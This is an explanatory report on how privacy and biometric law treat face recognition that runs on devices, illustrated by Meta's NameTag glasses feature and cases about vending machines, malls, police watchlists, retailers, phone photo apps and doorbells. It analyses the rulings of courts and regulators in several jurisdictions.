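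Later articles about how NameTag worked mostly rely on *WIRED*'s investigation. According to the retelling in Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*, the app had downloaded three models from Meta's servers: one to find faces in the camera's view, one to crop them and one to turn each crop into a template. The phone would then compare each template with a gallery of templates stored on the phone, and alert the wearer to a match. Techopedia reports that the unreleased screens showed the feature under the name "Connections", with an invitation to "remember the people you met".

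Two details in *WIRED*'s account matter most for privacy. The gallery was "configured to receive updates from Meta", as quoted from the magazine in AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. The app would also crop and index the faces it failed to recognise and save them in a folder labelled "pending", according to *Meta Quietly Added Facial-Recognition Tech to Smart Glasses*, a summary of the same investigation by the retailer Chase Tactical. Constantin also reports that the system stored unrecognised faces on the phone.

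EFF, a US digital-rights group, checked the findings by static analysis, examining the app's code without running it. It confirmed that the app could turn pictures of faces into biometric signatures. This is good evidence of what Meta had built, but static analysis can't show how accurately NameTag recognised people or whether Meta ever used it on anyone outside the company.

Meta replied that it had not released the feature or decided whether to, and that it was not building a central database. Constantin reports that the company also said the feature "does not exist". The models and code that EFF examined do exist, though the statement could be true of a product customers can use.

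Meta updated the app on 5 June. EFF found that the update had removed the models, the databases and the code for "Person recognized" alerts, leaving almost no trace of the system. Meta denied that the timing was related to *WIRED*'s report, according to Constantin. It wouldn't tell the magazine whether NameTag might return, or what had happened to any data from internal tests.

A month later Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said in an interview that the company was still considering face recognition. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, quotes him on what blind users ask for most: "People I know. What people that I know are here?" He said that veterans with brain injuries also wanted help remembering who they were talking to and how they knew them. In the same interview, which PCWPlus' *A Meta nagyon szeretne meggyőzni arról, hogy tök oké arcfelismerővel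 rohangálni* covers in Hungarian, he said that the phone itself would store and encrypt the face data.

In September, parents from Illinois and California sued Meta on behalf of their children and hope to represent many others. They allege that the company took children's photos from Facebook and Instagram to develop NameTag and to train image-generating models. Meta told *WIRED* that the suit is "without merit". The suit concerns how models are trained, which on-device processing does not change. A phone can run a finished model without sending anything out, but somebody first had to train that model on a large collection of faces.

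In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey investigated the glasses as a whole, not just NameTag. Mangalam (2026), in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*, reports that they called the glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". The senators gave Meta until 25 November to answer.

### Whether a local gallery means no central database

Bosworth's promise of local storage and *WIRED*'s finding about updates can both be true, because a template can reach the phone in different ways. If a blind woman takes pictures of her friends with her own glasses, her phone can make the templates, and Meta doesn't need them. If Meta makes templates from people's profile photos and sends them to her phone, its servers have processed those faces, even if Meta deletes the templates from them afterwards. The connection for updates made the second method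 possible. *WIRED*'s finding doesn't show that Meta used it, and an update might also have removed people's templates or replaced outdated ones.

A template of 512 numbers at 32 bits each is 2,048 bytes, so the download for 1,000 contacts would be only about 2 MB. Meta could add or remove people without the wearer noticing, and the matching would still happen entirely on the phone.

The "pending" folder of unmatched faces creates a separate problem, because it would fill up with passers-by who never spoke to the wearer. If a later update added one of them to the gallery, the app could in principle name a face it had saved days before. A blind user who wants to know which friends are in the room doesn't need the folder, so the phone could delete unmatched faces immediately. Someone with a failing memory might need it to save a new acquaintance after a conversation ends. Deleting unmatched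 faces after an hour would keep much of that benefit and remove most of the risk.

NameTag also shows how much phone owners depend on the supplier's next update. Meta installed the code and later removed it without asking owners or needing them to do anything. The design Bosworth described could protect people well when released, and an update could end that protection a month later. Warden and colleagues ban updates to their sealed module for this reason, but few people would buy a phone that nobody could update.

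### Whom an "on-device" label protects

Processing on the device can prevent the supplier's staff from looking at the owner's pictures, and hackers or police from getting them from the supplier's servers. This protection holds only if the product uploads neither pictures nor templates, including through backups and error reports. If the product uploads recognition results, the supplier should say so separately, because a company can truthfully say "we never see your video" while storing a minute-by-minute record of when its customers are at home.

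A *bystander*, someone the device senses who neither owns nor operates it, gets the same protection from the supplier. But she gets no protection from the person wearing the glasses, since local matching gives the wearer her name just as a server would. She is better off if the device can't match faces at all, or if it recognises only people who agreed to enrol and immediately deletes the data of everyone else. Bosworth's assurance that Meta wouldn't build a central database addresses a fear about Meta, but it doesn't prevent a wearer from identifying a stranger on a train who would rather stay anonymous.

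## Is a face collected if it is deleted within milliseconds?

Suppliers of cameras that count people or estimate their age often say that the cameras collect no personal information. They argue that the picture of a face exists only in working memory and that software overwrites it within milliseconds, before anyone can look at it. They say the device keeps only an anonymous result, such as "woman, 25 to 35".

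Deleting a face within milliseconds avoids collecting it only if collecting a picture means keeping it. A device *captures* a face when its sensor turns light into a picture in memory. It *records* the face if it writes the picture to lasting storage, such as a memory card. *Retention* is how long the picture, or anything derived from it, remains. *Output* is whatever the device sends out or acts on. A camera can capture a face without recording it, and its output can be kept for years after the picture is deleted.

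Regulators in Canada and Australia and the High Court in England have held that privacy law can apply even when a face is captured only for a moment. A British Columbia court's ruling was more favourable to suppliers, but it was about whether a class action could go ahead.

### Snack machines at the University of Waterloo

In February 2024 a snack machine at the University of Waterloo displayed an error message naming "FacialRecognition.App.exe". It was one of 29 that a contractor, Adaria, had installed on campus two months earlier. Students complained that the machines were capturing their faces without consent. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025) describes the investigation that followed. The office revised the report in August 2025 because the university had named the wrong software supplier, but the findings did not change.

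Each machine had a camera with a resolution of 1280 by 720 or 640 by 480 pixels. Software looked for faces in every video frame, extracted their features and estimated age and gender. It also compared each frame with the one before to avoid counting the same person twice. After a sale, the machine uploaded the time, the product, the estimated age and gender, and the number of people to the servers of its manufacturer, Invenda. The university said the software produced an age and gender for at most 80% of purchases.

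Invenda wrote that the software processed pictures locally, without storing them on "permanent memory mediums" or sending them over the internet. That statement is compatible with holding a picture in working memory. Mars, which had supplied the machines to Adaria, wrote that they could not capture imagery at all. The technical documents included a photographic-quality sample input picture with a clearly identifiable face.

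The university argued that the cameras' resolution was too low to identify anyone. The office cited research suggesting that identifying a stranger requires at least about 20 pixels across the face, and noted that these cameras had at least 640. Those 640 pixels span the whole frame, but the face of somebody buying a snack would still cover more than 20 of them. If the camera had a 60-degree field of view, a face 15 cm wide would cover 83 pixels at one metre and 20 at about four metres in a frame 640 pixels wide.

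Ontario's law for public bodies normally defines personal information as *recorded* information about an identifiable individual, but its rules on collection also cover information "that is not recorded". Holding a face in memory for a few milliseconds was therefore enough to count as collection.

A public body in Ontario may collect personal information only if a statute expressly authorises it, if it is for law enforcement, or if it is necessary for a lawful activity. Selling snacks is lawful, but the university could do it without knowing the buyer's age or gender. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario found that this information was at best helpful, so collecting faces to obtain it was a breach, even though each picture lasted only milliseconds. The university had also given no notice. In an earlier case, the same office accepted that McMaster University needed to make long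 video recordings of students during online exams so that instructors could review suspected cheating.

The investigation found no evidence that the companies had kept the pictures or used them again. The university had the software disabled in February 2024, and the machines were gone by the end of March.

### Five million records from shopping malls

The property company Cadillac Fairview also deleted its pictures, but it kept much more of the data derived from them. For eight weeks in 2018, it ran cameras behind the glass of map directories in 12 Canadian malls to estimate the number, ages and genders of visitors. Its software supplier stored 5,061,324 records, each containing a time, a location, estimates of age and gender, and a face template of 128 numbers.

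In a joint investigation, three privacy commissioners treated holding the picture in memory as one collection of personal information and creating the template as another (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *PIPEDA Findings #2020-004*, 2020). The commissioners took no further action because the company had already switched off the software and deleted the data it didn't need for legal purposes.

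Two shoppers then tried to sue on behalf of everyone who had used the directories. Justice Forth of the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused to certify a class action in *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2025). She found "no basis in fact" for the claim that the cameras had recorded faces or that the software had created personal information. She could not use the commissioners' report as proof of what it said, so her finding is not necessarily a rejection of their view. One of the shoppers' experts had relied on the report to explain how the software worked, so his account failed too. That left the evidence of the company's expert, Richard Zhang.

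Zhang himself described software that took images of faces and turned them into numbers. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario therefore reads "recorded" in the judgment as "permanently recorded", and notes that the judge described only the stored data as anonymous, not the original pictures. On this reading, the ruling does not affect the commissioners' finding about momentary capture. This reading seems right, especially since a certification hearing doesn't decide the merits of a case.

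The judge's conclusion about the stored templates is more open to question. Zhang made templates from 35 photographs of the two shoppers and searched the five million records for the closest match to each. Every match he could check came from the wrong province or date. He concluded that nobody could reliably find themselves in the data, and that software could not turn a template back into the original picture.

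But neither man had said which directory he used or at what time, and the test doesn't show that the cameras had captured either of them. If they hadn't, every match was false. Searching all the records at once also makes false matches far more likely. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate at which Espressif tests its models, one photograph would falsely match about 506 of the 5,061,324 records. The shoppers' expert narrowed the search for one man to 1,503 records by mall, dates of visit, gender and approximate age. At the same rate, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.15.

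Zhang replied that even a single remaining record would prove nothing, because the templates were so prone to false matches. He may be right about this software, though the judgment doesn't give its error rate on directory pictures. But his experiment can't show that face templates in general are anonymous, particularly when the time and place are stored with them.

The province's Court of Appeal upheld the refusal on 21 August 2026. Mach (2026), in *BCCA*, reports that the shoppers had not challenged the finding that a class action was the wrong procedure, which was enough for their appeal to fail. The court also saw no sign that anyone had suffered damage.

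### Faces checked against a watchlist

A system that looks for wanted people has to process everyone else's face too. South Wales Police may have scanned around 500,000 faces at about 50 events in 2017 and 2018, according to the High Court's judgment in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019). The software compared each face with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If it found no match, it immediately deleted the template and the cropped picture. The police kept the video from the cameras for 31 days.

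Edward Bridges, who had been near the cameras twice, argued that the police had interfered with his right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The police replied that the process was almost instantaneous and that no officer could see his biometric data. The judges disagreed, holding that Article 8 applies when a system captures, stores and processes biometric data, even momentarily.

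Deletion also made it impossible for Bridges to prove that the system had scanned him. The police conceded that it probably had, but the court said his being near the cameras would have been enough even without that concession. The shoppers in British Columbia, by contrast, had to show that at least two people could identify themselves as class members. Fast deletion can therefore protect an operator from claims as well as protect the people it scans.

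The High Court then rejected all of Bridges' claims because it considered the interference justified, according to Inside Privacy's *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable*. On appeal, the Court of Appeal ruled the scanning unlawful in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), mainly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

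The Australian hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in about 60 stores from 2018 to 2021 to look for people it linked to earlier violence or theft. If a customer didn't match, the system deleted their data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds. *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026) describes the company's argument that it had only "created" face templates during matching and had not collected them.

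Australia's privacy regulator rejected the argument that a face deleted within milliseconds is not collected in 2024, and the Administrative Review Tribunal did the same in February 2026. Australian law covers information that an organisation collects "for inclusion in a record", and the tribunal held that working memory can be such a record. The law firm KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* explains that why the faces were held mattered, not how long. Bunnings needed them in memory to compare them.

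Bunnings nevertheless won on the most important point, which was whether it could scan customers without their consent. The tribunal accepted that it could, because the company reasonably believed this was necessary to deal with serious violence and theft by repeat offenders. Rapid deletion helped its case by reducing the intrusion and the risk of a data breach. The tribunal still found that Bunnings had not informed customers properly or assessed the privacy risks in a structured way. The regulator did not appeal. A separate case against the retailer Kmart remains under review.

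The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Facial Recognition Technology* (July 2026) tells retailers that there is "no minimum temporal threshold for collection". A time limit would be a poor measure of intrusion. If the law ignored any face held for less than 10 milliseconds, Bunnings' servers would be exempt, but a hobbyist's original ESP32, which takes at least five seconds to recognise a face, would not. A processor that does 10 billion multiplications a second can compare a template of 128 numbers with about 326,000 others in 4.17 milliseconds, and faster chips could make even larger searches within the same limit.

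### The European distinction between detecting and identifying

The argument that a face deleted within milliseconds was never collected is even weaker under EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the "processing" of personal data, which it defines as any operation on the data, including collection, storage and erasure. Software that analyses an identifiable face and then deletes it processes personal data at every step.

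The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives the example of a shop that chooses advertisements by customers' age and gender. The special protection doesn't apply if the system only classifies people and makes no templates to identify them. The shop still needs a legal basis for the processing and must tell people about it.

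If the shop wants to recognise a customer when she returns, the stricter rules apply from the start, even if it never learns her name. The Board also describes a hotel that scans faces to spot important guests who have agreed to this. The hotel needs consent from every other guest it scans, because it must process their faces to check whether they are on its list.

Invenda assured Adaria, the contractor at Waterloo, that its machines complied with the GDPR. Even if they did, they could still have collected personal data, because the GDPR permits organisations to process such data under certain conditions.

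### Why the rulings differ

| System | What remained when nobody matched, or after classification | Did the law cover momentary capture? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterloo snack machines | Sale records with estimated age and gender | Yes | Unlawful, because selling snacks didn't require it |
| Cadillac Fairview directories | Age, gender, time, location and a face template | Yes, according to three commissioners | No further action by the commissioners; class action refused |
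| South Wales Police | Ordinary video for 31 days | Yes | Unlawful on appeal, chiefly because officers had too much discretion |
| Bunnings | No face data from the matching | Yes | Scanning without consent allowed; failures over notice and risk assessment |

Some of the differences come from the wording of the law. Ontario's law already covered unrecorded information, so the university's point about milliseconds did little to help its case. The Australian tribunal reached the same result only by deciding that working memory counts as a record. If it had read "record" as lasting storage, Bunnings might have won without having to justify anything. In Illinois, some disputes about biometric data depend instead on who controls it.

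Other differences reflect what people think privacy is for. On one view, it protects people from the harm that others can do with information about them, so a picture that is soon deleted and that nobody sees does little damage. The British Columbia courts, which were dealing with a claim for compensation, gave great weight to the absence of proven harm. On another view, privacy gives people some say over who photographs and analyses them, and they lose some of that say as soon as the picture is taken. The High Court in *Bridges* took this approach when it described personal autonomy as the central value behind Article 8.

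The second view better explains why watchlists trouble people whose faces never match anyone on them. Someone on the way to a rugby game has had her face compared with suspects' faces, whether or not any trace of the comparison remains. The first view better explains why briefly estimating a snack buyer's age seems a minor wrong.

### Doors, counters and watchlists

An ordinary automatic door detects people with radar or an infrared sensor. It doesn't form a picture that could identify anybody, so it doesn't collect a face under any of these approaches. Suppose a university in Ontario replaces the sensor with a camera that can show faces but outputs only "open". By the reasoning in the Waterloo report, the camera collects personal information. The university would probably also fail the necessity test, because a public body must use another way to achieve its purpose if one exists, and the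 old sensor worked. A shop in Australia would have more freedom, since the stricter rules there cover faces used for automatic identification or verification.

A person counter is harder to judge, because its model may analyse a much coarser picture than its sensor takes. In a frame 96 pixels wide, with the same 60-degree field of view, a face is about 12 pixels wide at one metre and four at three metres, which is too few to identify a stranger. But if the sensor captures 640 by 480 pixels and software then shrinks the frame, a recognisable face may exist briefly in memory. A supplier who wants to avoid collecting faces should therefore use a sensor or lens that never forms a sharp image of one.

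Even if the face is deleted within milliseconds, the device's output may be personal information. Ontario's definition covers information that could reasonably identify someone when combined with other information. The presence sensor in the one-bedroom flat described earlier doesn't need to show a face, but its log records when the tenant is home, and the landlord knows who the tenant is.

A watchlist check that deletes non-matches is the clearest case of collection, because the device makes a template of each face to find out who the person is. The promise to delete also doesn't cover people whom the software wrongly matches. With 800 people on the list and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the earlier formula gives about 171 false alarms for a rugby crowd of 21,500 faces. South Wales Police could keep the picture behind an alert for up to 24 hours and the match report for 31 days.

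### Whether the rule covers too much

If every capture counts as collection, the law may cover parking cameras, robot vacuum cleaners and lamps that detect people. Operators would have to assess devices that do almost no harm and post notices about them, and people might stop reading the notices. The rule could also give suppliers less reason to pay for a sealed module that deletes every frame, because the law would treat it like a camera that records everything.

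The usual reply is that collection can be lawful, and that tests of necessity and proportionality separate harmless devices from intrusive ones. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner tells retailers who rely on the exceptions for threats and crime to consider whether face recognition would work, whether a less intrusive method is available, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. It adds that a system isn't necessary just because it is "available, convenient, affordable or desirable", so a $15 price doesn't justify using one. The Bunnings case shows that deleting faces quickly can count in a system's favour under these tests.

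This reply is weaker in Ontario, where a public body can't collect personal information that is merely helpful, however slight the intrusion. It might have to reject a harmless camera-based lamp because an infrared one would do. That is a small loss if the cheaper infrared sensor works just as well, but a camera can sometimes do more, such as tell a fallen patient from an empty room, and the institution then has to prove that it needs this ability.

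A stronger reason for the broad rule is that someone has to be able to check whether faces are really deleted. The University of Waterloo argued that if the machines collected no personal information, the commissioner had no power to investigate them. If the office had accepted this, letters from Invenda and Mars could have ended the inquiry, even though the technical documents contradicted one of them. Deletion also depends on software, which an update can change.

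In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board gives a narrower exemption, under which the GDPR doesn't apply to a parking camera built or adjusted so that it collects no information about people, such as number plates or recognisable passers-by. An inspector can check this by looking at the pictures the sensor produces, without relying on a supplier's account of how quickly software erases them.

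## Who is legally responsible for data that stays on the device?

After a court accepts that a camera has collected a face, it must still decide who is legally responsible. At Waterloo, the university had allowed the snack machines onto its campus. Responsibility is harder to assign when a phone sorts its owner's photos by face. The *supplier* wrote the software but may never see the results. The *operator*, here the phone's owner, may not know that the phone makes face templates. The *bystander*, perhaps a friend in one of the photos, has not agreed to any of this and can't delete her template.

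Privacy laws generally assign responsibility to whoever has control, but they differ on what that person must control. The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data, even if they don't hold it. In a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, the EU's Court of Justice held that a religious community could be jointly responsible for notes its members took while preaching door to door. The community had organised and encouraged the preaching, and it didn't matter whether it could read the notes. Courts applying Illinois law increasingly consider whether the company itself can access the data, which gives the supplier of an offline recogniser a stronger defence.

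### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers scans of face geometry as well as the voiceprints at issue in the Siri case. A company "in possession of" such data must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and plan to destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Before it may "collect, capture" or "otherwise obtain" the data, the company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release.

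Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) lets people sue without proving harm. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Illinois courts allowed a separate claim for every scan until legislators limited damages to one recovery per person in 2024. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court applied the limit in April to cases already pending. Somebody whose face an app had scanned in 1,000 photos could have claimed at least $1 million under the old reading, but can now claim at most $5,000.

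### Controlling the software or controlling the data

In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021), iPhone users sued over the Photos app, which scans pictures for faces and groups the frequent ones in a "People" album. They alleged that users couldn't open the database on the phone where Apple kept the face templates, delete the templates or turn off the scanning. A federal judge in southern Illinois held that if these claims were true, Apple had "complete and exclusive control" over the data, and let the suit continue.

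An Illinois appeals court reached a different result in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), which concerned unlocking a phone with a fingerprint or face. It held that the plaintiffs' theory "equates the product with the company", when it is the owner who uses the phone to capture her own data. She could also switch the features off and delete the data, so the court didn't have to decide whether the result would be different if she couldn't. Biometric Update's *Apple wins US biometric privacy case on appeal* noted that it was also an open question whether Apple's software updates might give the company some control.

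In *Bhavilai v. Microsoft* (2024), a federal judge in Chicago held that Microsoft's control over face-scanning software in Windows didn't amount to control over the scans, and that licensing a tool for collecting data isn't the same as collecting the data.

A single change in the alleged facts can reverse the result. The 2024 district court ruling in *G.T. v. Samsung* describes an earlier suit against BD, a medical technology company. The court in that suit first dismissed the claim because the complaint didn't explain how anyone's biometric data had reached BD's systems. It let the claim proceed after the plaintiffs alleged that BD stored the data both on the device and on its own servers. Hanwha, a camera maker, by contrast, won its case because it had no access to the footage or data of the company using its cameras.

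### The Samsung ruling and the drawing tool

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, sided with the *Bhavilai* approach on 7 August 2026 in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*. Samsung's preinstalled Gallery app makes a template of every face it finds in a saved photo, then groups photos of the same person. The plaintiffs said they couldn't disable this, and that Samsung alone decided what the app collected and how the phone stored it.

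The court reasoned that "possession" ordinarily means having control of something or holding it at one's disposal. The Illinois Supreme Court had already said that "collect", "capture" and "obtain" all mean gaining control. Both duties therefore applied only if Samsung controlled the templates, and designing the app that made them wasn't enough. The court thought the Act was aimed at cases such as a restaurant scanning its workers' fingerprints, not at templates that "remain parked within the confines of the user's own personal device".

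The court illustrated this with a hypothetical company that sells a camera lucida, a drawing tool with a prism that makes a person's image appear on the paper for the user to trace. An artist who traces portraits and keeps them in a portfolio may have captured her sitters' faces. The company has no control over the portfolio and doesn't know whether she draws people or only fruit.

The court conceded that the example might stretch the Act too far. It is also an imperfect match for Samsung's case, because Gallery processes every face automatically, whereas an artist chooses each face she draws. A phone maker can also change its app with an update after the sale, which isn't possible with a prism. The comparison is more convincing on the question that decided the case, whether the company could access the data.

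The plaintiffs never alleged that the templates were stored anywhere except on their phones, that Samsung forced them to photograph faces, or that Samsung could access, modify or use the templates. A well-supported claim that Samsung had access, or kept copies elsewhere, could have saved the suit. The plaintiffs pointed out that owners could back up photos to Samsung's cloud until September 2021, but the court wouldn't assume that the templates were backed up too. It also gave little weight to a privacy policy statement that Samsung "may collect" biometrics.

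This is hard for people who can't see inside the product, because they have to describe where its data go before they can use the lawsuit to demand the company's internal documents. The court acknowledged the problem but said that patents and other public material reveal a good deal. Examining an app's code, as EFF did with NameTag, could also supply the missing facts. A face gallery that accepts updates from the supplier looks much more like control than anything the Samsung owners described.

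The law firm Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) points out that the ruling binds only federal courts in the circuit. The judges were predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would read the Act, and that court could still read it differently. The federal judges also assumed, without deciding, that Samsung's templates were biometric data. The district court had held that they weren't, because they couldn't identify anyone, and other courts are split on whether the Act covers only data that can identify someone.

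### Apple Photos and the copies in iCloud

*Hazlitt* is ongoing and now concerns Apple's servers as well as its phones. On 5 June 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel certified the case as a class action. According to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026), she found enough evidence that Apple had collected faceprints and "automatically uploaded them to the iCloud Photo Library".

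9to5Mac's *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos’ face recognition* gives the definitions of the three groups she certified, all limited to Illinois citizens:

- **Local Device Class.** People whose own Apple device had put a photo of them into a People album since September 2016.
- **iCloud Subclass.** People who had a People album labelled with their name or another identifier, and who used iCloud for photo storage, in the same period.
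- **iCloud Faceprint Subclass.** People with newer software, at least 10 GB of iCloud storage and at least 5,000 photos and videos in iCloud, whose device had put a photo of them into a People album. This group starts on 25 March 2025.

The last group exists because the plaintiffs claim that Apple began storing some users' faceprints on its own servers long after the suit began in 2020, as Cult of Mac's *Apple Photos lawsuit over facial recognition data can move forward* reports. The article puts the groups at roughly 6.5 million, 1 million and 2.6 million people and treats the smaller two as additional. But under the class definitions, everyone in the Faceprint Subclass also belongs to the Local Device Class, so adding the figures would count people twice. Damages for 6.5 million people would range from $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion.

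According to *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026), Apple says its numerical vectors can't recreate a face and have no inherent link to a name. The company also says it can't access the vectors and doesn't know who appears in anyone's albums. On 30 July the Seventh Circuit refused to hear an early appeal against class certification. Eight days later it decided *G.T.*, which rejected the reasoning that had allowed *Hazlitt* to proceed in 2021. The decision hurts the Local Device Class most, because that class's definition doesn't require any data to leave the phone.

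Judge Rosenstengel ruled again on 30 September. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* that the judge treated encrypted data in the cloud as Apple's under the Act, but decertified one of the three classes. She granted part of Apple's request for judgment without a trial, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Photos faceprint privacy lawsuit pared down a bit, will continue* (2026), but rejected most of it, according to Holland's *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* (2026). Apple therefore still faces a trial or a settlement, though no court has found it liable.

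The encryption ruling raises the question of what control means. A company that stores encrypted templates without the key can't read them or match a face against them, but it can delete them, lose them or refuse to give them back. Apple has a good argument if control means being able to use the information, but if it means having custody of the file, encryption doesn't change who has control. The definition of possession that the Seventh Circuit adopted, having control of something or holding it at one's disposal, allows either reading. *G.T.* doesn't settle the question because the plaintiffs alleged neither custody nor access.

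### A camera that watches the driver

The same question has come up for cars. Some Hyundai models use a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road, and Kathleen deGrasse sued because the company hadn't obtained her written consent. Judge Kennelly dismissed the suit, *deGrasse v. Hyundai Motor America*, in May 2025 because she hadn't alleged that Hyundai could access the system's data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hyundai Defeats Privacy Suit Over Driver Alertness System Data* (2025). It wasn't enough that dealers or the police might collect that data, or that Hyundai had given insurers other data.

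The Seventh Circuit heard her appeal on 11 February 2026. *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row* (Bott, 2026) reports that judges doubted that Hyundai controlled the data, though one suggested that the Illinois Supreme Court might need to answer the question. The appeal appears to be still pending. Since the hearing, *G.T.* has made it harder for her to win unless she can show that Hyundai can access the car's memory.

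### The person who runs the camera

If the supplier isn't responsible because the user captures the data, the user may be responsible instead. The drawing-tool example suggests this, since the artist captures the faces. BIPA defines a "private entity" to include "any individual", and it has no general exception for private life. Under that wording, a homeowner in Illinois whose doorbell makes templates of visitors may need a signed release from each of them. But courts have mostly applied the Act to employers and other businesses, and a judge might balk at applying it to a family's doorbell.

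The GDPR has an exception for a person acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice read the same exception in the older data protection directive narrowly. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had put a camera under the roof of his house after several attacks on his home. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite, and recorded in a loop onto a hard disk, with no screen for live viewing. When somebody shot out a window with a catapult, the police used the footage to identify two suspects, one of whom complained about the filming.

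The Court held that a camera covering even part of a public space points outward from the home, so running it isn't a *purely* household activity. Ryneš therefore had to follow data protection law, but the ruling didn't make his camera illegal. He could argue under that law that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his property and family.

His camera stored footage, so the ruling doesn't directly cover a recogniser that deletes every frame. The GDPR probably still applies, because erasing data counts as processing. A doorbell that identifies passers-by also falls under the stricter rules for biometric data. Its owner would normally need explicit consent from each passer-by, which is much harder than persuading a judge that a plain camera is justified.

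The exception is wider for cameras that people carry. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines, a tourist who films a holiday and shows the video only to friends and family is exempt, even if strangers appear in it. The exemption would be harder to defend if the tourist's glasses named those strangers, because the tourist would then be searching for information about particular people and not just recording a trip. The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on this distinction.

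### The doorbell in Oxfordshire

In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), an English court applied these rules to a dispute between neighbours. Jon Woodard had installed a Ring doorbell and several other cameras around his home, saying he wanted to deter crime after thieves tried to take his car. His neighbour, Mary Fairhurst, sued him for harassment, nuisance and breach of data protection law.

The judge in the county court at Oxford assessed each device separately. She accepted that the doorbell's video was justified because it caught Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past, but she found the camera overlooking the driveway excessive. She was most critical of the microphones, which picked up speech well beyond the area in view, and she thought Woodard could have prevented crime with something less intrusive. Fairhurst won her data protection claim and her harassment claim, the latter partly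 because Woodard had misled her about what the cameras did.

The nuisance claim over the cameras failed because, at the time, English courts didn't treat overlooking a neighbour as a nuisance. The UK Supreme Court changed that in 2023, when it ruled for the owners of glass-walled flats opposite a viewing platform at the Tate Modern gallery. County court decisions don't bind other judges, but the ruling against Woodard shows that a private person can be liable for using an ordinary consumer camera. His case didn't involve face recognition. If his device had sent out only "Mary, 8:40", it would have collected less sound and fewer pictures, but his interest in deterring thieves would hardly have justified a log of her movements.

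### Whom the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act regulates recognition systems themselves, wherever the model runs. It bans some uses, including building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bars police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few listed purposes such as looking for missing people. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

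The Act classes other *remote biometric identification* as high-risk. This means identifying people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. It doesn't include verification. Suppliers of high-risk systems must assess and document the risks, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

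Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt. Individuals who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity" are also exempt from the duties of users. A shop that runs a watchlist will therefore have those duties, but someone who wears face-recognising glasses for personal use will not. The glasses' maker will probably still have to meet the high-risk rules, even if every template stays on the wearer's phone.

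The maker of a cheap camera board may not be responsible under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its supplier states, and a company can sell a board for general experiments without mentioning strangers' faces. A hobbyist who then turns the board into a face recogniser may count as a supplier, because the Act treats people who build a system for their own use as suppliers in some circumstances. The personal exemption mentions only users, so it may not cover the hobbyist as a supplier.

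### Whether a private person falls between the laws

The gap in these laws is smaller than critics' examples can suggest, once we consider what the user does with the device. Critics can describe a man who buys an offline recogniser, enrols a photograph of his former partner and waits for an alert. In their example, the supplier controls no data, the man isn't a business, and the AI Act doesn't cover him.

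| Use of an offline face recogniser | Illinois's biometric law | GDPR | User's duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident recognises guests inside the home | Wording appears to require a release | Probably exempt | None |
| A resident recognises people on the pavement | Wording appears to require a release | Applies, on the reasoning in *Ryneš* | None |
| A glasses wearer names strangers on a train | Wording appears to require a release | Probably applies, but unsettled | None |
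| A shop checks customers against a watchlist | Requires a release | Applies | High-risk duties from December 2027 |

Criminal law also covers much of what the man does. Illinois defines stalking to include repeatedly monitoring or observing someone "by any action, method, device, or means", if the watcher should know that this would frighten or seriously distress a reasonable person. England's harassment law lists "watching or spying on a person" as an example of stalking. Neither law requires the device to have stored a picture or sent anything to a server. Voyeurism laws also protect people who are undressed or doing something private, though this rarely happens in view of a front-door camera.

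These laws fit a man who watches one woman for weeks, but they fit much less well when he identifies a stranger on a train once, because stalking usually requires repeated conduct and the stranger's face was in plain view. The claim of a legal gap is strongest in US states without a strong biometric law, where the stranger may have no claim against either the man or the supplier.

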